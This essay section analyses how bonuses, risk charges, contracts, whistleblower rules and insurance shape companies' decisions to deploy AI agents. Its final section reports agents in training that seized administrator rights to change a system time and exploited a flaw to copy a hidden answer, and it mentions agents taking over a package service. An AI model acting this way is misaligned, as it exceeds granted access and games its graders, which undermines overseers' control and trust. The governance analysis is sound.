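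## Aligning the incentives of managers, suppliers and agents

OpenAI's executives reportedly told staff who wanted better monitoring that tests had to move fast so that models could be released on time. A timely release brings in revenue and raises the value of employees' shares, while much of the damage from the July break-in fell on another company. Companies that use agents but don't build them have a similar problem, because the people who gain from a fast rollout seldom bear a rare, very large loss.

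### A bad bet that pays the manager

Suppose a manager can introduce an agent that saves $2 million a year but has a 2% chance each year of causing a $150 million loss. The payments agent could lose that much if it had no cap and ran at full speed for a little over four hours. On average, the company can expect:

$2 million − (2% × $150 million) = −$1 million a year

The company should turn this agent down. But a manager who gets 5% of the savings as a bonus would gain $100,000 a year from using it. If the company takes back the year's bonus after a disaster (a clawback), the manager still keeps it 98% of the time, so the expected bonus is $98,000. To change the manager's decision, a penalty would have to take another $4.9 million from the manager after a disaster, which few managers could pay.

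Experience won't correct the mistake quickly either, because a manager who stays three years has a 94% chance of leaving before anything goes wrong, with $300,000 in bonuses and a good record.

The company can instead charge the manager's unit for the risk. It subtracts $3 million a year from the unit's results, so the agent shows a loss of $1 million and the manager loses the bonus. No money leaves the company, because the charge only changes the figure used to calculate the manager's pay.

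The example leaves out the risk of dismissal and a damaged reputation. If losing the job would cost the manager $2 million in future earnings, a 2% chance of losing it is an expected loss of $40,000, and the manager still comes out $58,000 ahead on average. Many managers would refuse anyway out of caution or concern for the people an agent could hurt, but a company shouldn't pay them to take the risk.

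It also assumes that the company could pay for the disaster. If the company is worth $60 million, its shareholders can't lose more than that, so their expected loss is only $1.2 million a year. They gain from the agent on average, while creditors and victims bear the rest of the loss. Paying managers in shares won't solve this, because the shareholders have the same incentive. A board that counts serious damage to outsiders as catastrophic should base the charge on the full $150 million.

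### Estimating the risk

This agent breaks even if the yearly chance of disaster is 1.33%. At 1% it earns the company $500,000 a year on average, and at 2% it loses $1 million. No company will have enough experience to tell a 1% chance from a 2% chance, because even at 2% there is a 55% chance of going 30 years without a disaster.

The manager also has a reason to argue for a low estimate. If the company accepts 0.5%, the charge falls to $750,000 and the manager gets a bonus of $62,500. Someone who gains nothing from the agent, such as the chief risk officer, should therefore set the charge. That person could start at the high end of a plausible range and lower the charge when the unit produces evidence, such as good results from shutdown drills.

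A hard limit makes the estimate much less important. With a $1 million hourly cap, and staff who stop a failure within the hour, the expected loss falls from $3 million a year to $20,000. Even if the chance of failure were 20%, the expected loss would be only $200,000. The risk charge also gives the manager a reason to ask for the cap.

The table compares these arrangements. In the third, the company holds back four years of bonuses, so the manager has $400,000 at stake.

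| Arrangement | What the manager expects | What the company expects, before bonuses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus on savings alone | $100,000 | −$1 million | The manager bears none of the loss |
| Clawback of one year's bonus | $98,000 | −$1 million | The manager has little to lose |
| Four years of bonuses at stake | $92,000 | −$1 million | The manager still has too little to lose |
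| $3 million risk charge | Nothing, so the manager declines | Nothing | The result depends on the estimate |
| $1 million cap and a $20,000 charge | $99,000 | $1.98 million | Many harms have no simple cap |

### Deferred pay and clawback in banking

British banks have to hold back part of the bonuses of staff who can expose the bank to serious risk. Under rules in force since October 2025, a bank defers 40% of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60% of the rest for at least four years, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025). On a bonus of £1 million, it would hold back £468,000. The minimum used to be seven years for senior managers and five for other risk-takers. According to the Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025*, regulators also strongly encouraged banks to take failures of risk management into account when setting bonuses.

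Deferring a bonus for four years gives the company enough time to discover most frauds and break-ins that have already happened. Four years is much too short for a disaster with a 2% chance of happening each year, because there is a 92% chance that no such disaster would happen before the company paid the bonus.

The evidence on whether these rules work is thin. Central Banking's *BoE paper reports ‘lab experiment’ on banker bonuses* describes an experiment in which some people received a share of their investment gains and lost nothing when investments failed. They took more risk than they would have with their own money. Other participants had a capped bonus or one they could lose before receiving it (malus). Bank Underground's *How do bonus structures affect risk and effort choices?* (2019) explains that a cap can discourage effort because it limits the reward, while malus doesn't have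 this drawback. But the participants were playing games for small sums. In a separate experiment with 153 students, a scheme that allowed negative bonuses increased risk-taking, and deferral initially had no effect.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Removing Limits on Bankers' Incentive Pay Affects Bank Risk and Value* (2025) found no empirical evidence that pay restrictions were either necessary or sufficient to curb risk at banks. The case that one-sided bonuses encourage risk is therefore stronger than the case for any particular remedy. Clawback costs little and is worth having, but a board shouldn't count on it to prevent a catastrophe.

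### Microsoft's security bonus

Microsoft began linking executives' pay to security after a series of breaches. ITPro reported that one-third of the individual-performance part of their bonuses would depend on how a board committee, advised by an outside party, reviewed their security work.

Security accounted for 10% of the cash bonus of Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, in the year to June 2025. The target for that part was $750,000, and the board scored it at 140% out of a possible 200%. He therefore received $1.05 million for security, about 1% of his total pay of $96.5 million. Stock awards made up $84.2 million of the total. According to Microsoft, those awards depended on revenue growth and the return to shareholders, with no separate measure for security.

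The board explains the 140% mainly by citing effort, such as devoting the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to security and helping more than 700 rural hospitals. It also mentions "quantifiable progress" in areas such as detecting threats, but gives no figures. A shareholder can't tell from this what would have earned a score of 50%.

Constantin (October 2026) reported in *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’* that Nadella's pay had fallen to $90.6 million. A 5% drop in revenue from Xbox content had helped reduce his cash bonus.

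A board that wants a stronger link could make the whole bonus depend on a few conditions that managers control. For example, executives responsible for a high-risk agent would receive no bonus, in cash or shares, until the agent had passed its latest shutdown drill and staff had finished all overdue repairs. Executives are less likely to neglect a condition that can block their entire bonus than a measure worth 1% of their pay.

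Microsoft's clawback has a different weakness. The company can recover pay after it corrects its accounts, whoever was at fault. Otherwise, it can recover pay only if an executive committed, knew about or was wilfully blind to a significant legal or compliance violation. An agent could cause a disaster without such a violation, or without the executive hearing of any warning. For catastrophic failures, a board could adopt a rule that lets it recover pay from the executive in charge of the area where the failure happened, even if the executive didn't know about the problem.

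### Targets that reward AI use for its own sake

In 2026, several technology companies counted the tokens (word fragments) each employee used, to encourage them to use more AI. Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, relays a report that Amazon employees ran trivial tasks to climb a leaderboard of AI use. Amazon had told them the figures wouldn't count in performance reviews, but some worried that managers were watching anyway. A Meta employee built a leaderboard covering about 85,000 workers, which recorded more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million per worker. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, describes similar behaviour at Microsoft and Salesforce.

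The companies soon scrapped the tracking, according to Fortune (2026), and an Amazon executive asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI". Uber spent its annual AI budget in four months. According to LeadDev, Uber concluded that using more tokens raised costs without necessarily making developers more productive.

Counting use has some merit when a company first adopts AI tools. DORA, a research programme on software development, argues that a leaderboard can get hesitant employees to try new tools, and that a company can't benefit from tools nobody uses. Counting the employees who have tried a tool would encourage this with less waste than ranking them by the tokens they use.

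A target for AI use can lead teams to waste tokens, which costs money but is seldom dangerous. It also gives managers a reason to deploy agents early and keep them running, which is more dangerous when the agents have live credentials. A suspended agent uses no tokens, so a manager who stops one falls behind on the target. Directors should ask whether any bonus or performance review depends on how much AI a team uses, and exclude from that measure any agents that could do serious harm.

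### Whether safety bonuses hide incidents

Safety bonuses can encourage people to conceal incidents. Suppose a manager loses $10,000 for each near miss that is reported or that auditors discover, and auditors discover one in ten of those that nobody reports. Hiding a near miss then costs the manager $1,000 on average, compared with $10,000 for reporting it.

Bonuses based on incident counts can also reward managers who haven't reduced the risk of a large accident, because a low rate of small accidents can be a poor measure of that risk. The drilling contractor Transocean gave executives safety bonuses for 2010, the year its Deepwater Horizon rig exploded and killed 11 people, because its overall incident rate had been low.

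The objection is right about bonuses for low incident counts, but a company can instead pay managers for fast shutdown drills and repairs finished on time. Managers should lose nothing for a near miss they report promptly, but they should lose the whole bonus if an auditor finds it first. Paying for each report would produce many trivial ones. Auditors could instead plant 20 forged invoices and count how many the team detects and reports, since the team can't improve that score by withholding reports.

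Managers may still hide a failure so large that reporting it would end their careers. The company therefore needs evidence that managers don't control, such as bank records, and protection for their staff.

### Protecting staff who stop an agent or report a problem

Employees are under pressure not to suspend an agent, because a person who does so by mistake is easy to blame, while many people share the blame for a failure that nobody stopped. The company can reduce this pressure by covering the cost of good-faith false alarms from a central budget. If mistakenly stopping the payments agent costs $5,000, the money shouldn't come out of the finance team's results or anyone's bonus.

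Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report a problem, so they offer little protection to someone who stops an agent and turns out to be wrong. Only the company's own policy can reliably protect that person.

Since January 2026, California's law on frontier AI has barred developers of the most capable models from retaliating against employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection applies if the employees have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer an anonymous reporting channel, give whoever made a report monthly updates, and pass reports to officers and directors every quarter.

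Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An OpenAI employee who reported in June that agents had taken over a package service couldn't have been sure the law would protect them. A developer's own policy should protect any honest report about an agent, no matter who makes it or how small the danger seems.

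That law does not cover most deployers. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of public companies who report suspected shareholder fraud or violations of SEC rules. A report that the payments agent bypasses approvals might qualify, because SEC rules require controls over financial reporting. EU law requires companies with at least 50 workers to have a reporting channel, and the AI Act extends whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of it.

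### Who pays under the supplier's contract

Business software contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability at the fees the customer paid in the past year, and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. Under such a contract, if the payments agent costs $300,000 a year and loses $18 million, the vendor would owe at most $300,000, or less than 2% of the loss. A vendor that charges for each payment also earns more when the agent holds fewer invoices for review.

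Vendors do offer indemnities, which are promises to cover specified losses, and large customers can sometimes negotiate higher limits. Sharma's claim that a company can't buy an indemnity for an agent acting on its behalf is therefore too strong if taken literally. But an indemnity protects the company only to the extent that the vendor can pay, and the people an agent harms may still be able to sue the company that used it.

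A sensible contract assigns each loss to the party that could most easily have prevented it. The vendor should be liable for a faulty model update or a stop function that doesn't work, and the company deploying the agent for credentials it made too broad. The company should ask for a higher limit on the vendor's liability for its share of these failures. It should also require the vendor to warn it promptly when the same agent fails at another customer, since a vendor worried about sales may prefer to wait.

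Contracts are harder to design when agents from several companies work together. Reid and colleagues observe that misaligned incentives can cause new kinds of failure in these settings. For example, a supplier gains when its billing agent gets an invoice processed quickly. The payments agent's vendor may gain too, which would leave the company paying the invoice as the only one with a financial reason to delay it.

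### What insurance covers

Insurance could serve much the same purpose as a risk charge, because the insurer sets a price for the risk without sharing in the savings. If an insurer wanted $3.5 million a year to cover the $150 million loss, the company would learn that the agent costs more than it saves. Insurance would work less well if the insurer missed the risk, or if being insured made the company careless. To discourage carelessness, insurers usually make the customer pay the first part of any loss.

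But many ordinary policies won't cover an agent's failure. General liability insurance mainly covers injury and property damage, so it wouldn't normally replace money the payments agent sent to a thief. A crime or cyber policy might, if its wording covers transfers that the company's own software authorised. Verisk, which writes standard wording for US insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for directors' and professional liability policies, ruling out claims that arise from any use of AI.

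Sharma recommends checking whether directors' insurance would cover a failure by an AI agent, and thinks most boards are probably "materially underinsured". Sharma offers no data for this, but the check takes little effort. The company can give its broker a written account of the $18 million payments failure and ask which policies would pay, how much, and which exclusions the insurer might cite.

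Insurers have reason to be cautious, because one fault in a popular model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. Some newer cover therefore depends on an audit. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, publishes a standard for agents, AIUC-1, and combines audits against it with insurance. This gives a vendor a financial reason to fix what the auditor finds. But an audit applies to the agent as it was on a certain date, so the company should ask whether a later model update or new permission would affect its cover.

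### What the agent is rewarded for

Changing people's incentives won't help much if the agent's own target rewards dangerous behaviour. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader checks only the result, it can reward a method that nobody wanted.

OpenAI found examples of this in the training of models involved in the Hugging Face incident. In one task, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social network with a specified update time, but the page had no way to set it. The agent searched its environment, found that its browser ran with administrator rights, and used them to take control of the machine and change the time. In another task, an agent had to recreate a software library by testing inputs against a hidden original. It exploited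 a flaw to reach the original program and copied the answer.

Both agents received a reward, which made such behaviour more likely in future. OpenAI tries to repair faulty tasks but says it can't easily ensure that every problem in such large training runs has an intended solution. It adds that developers sometimes want an agent to find a shortcut. The company plans to set thresholds for intervening when misbehaviour appears during training. A developer's board should ask who applies such thresholds, and whether that person's bonus depends on finishing the run on schedule.

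A deployer usually doesn't train the model, but choosing between versions of an agent's instructions can have an effect similar to training. Suppose the finance team tests two versions on the same 1,000 invoices, 20 of them forged, and counts any invoice held for review as late.

| Result | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices held for review | 60 | 10 |
| Forged invoices caught | 18 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
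| Invoices paid on time | 94% | 99% |
| Paid to forgers, at $10,000 each | $20,000 | $160,000 |

If the team has a target for paying on time, it will choose version B. But reviewing the 50 extra invoices in version A would cost about $1,000 at $20 each and save $140,000. The team should compare versions by their total cost, including wrong payments. Someone outside the team should count the errors, and the agent shouldn't be able to change the count.

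Even this better measure misses the largest risk, because a test on 1,000 ordinary invoices won't include a $150 million disaster. Sharma advises companies to slow agents down by requiring a person to authorise high-stakes actions at set points. These pauses make an agent look worse on any measure of speed. The company should therefore exclude required review time from its on-time figures, or the finance team and the vendor will both have a reason to remove the review.
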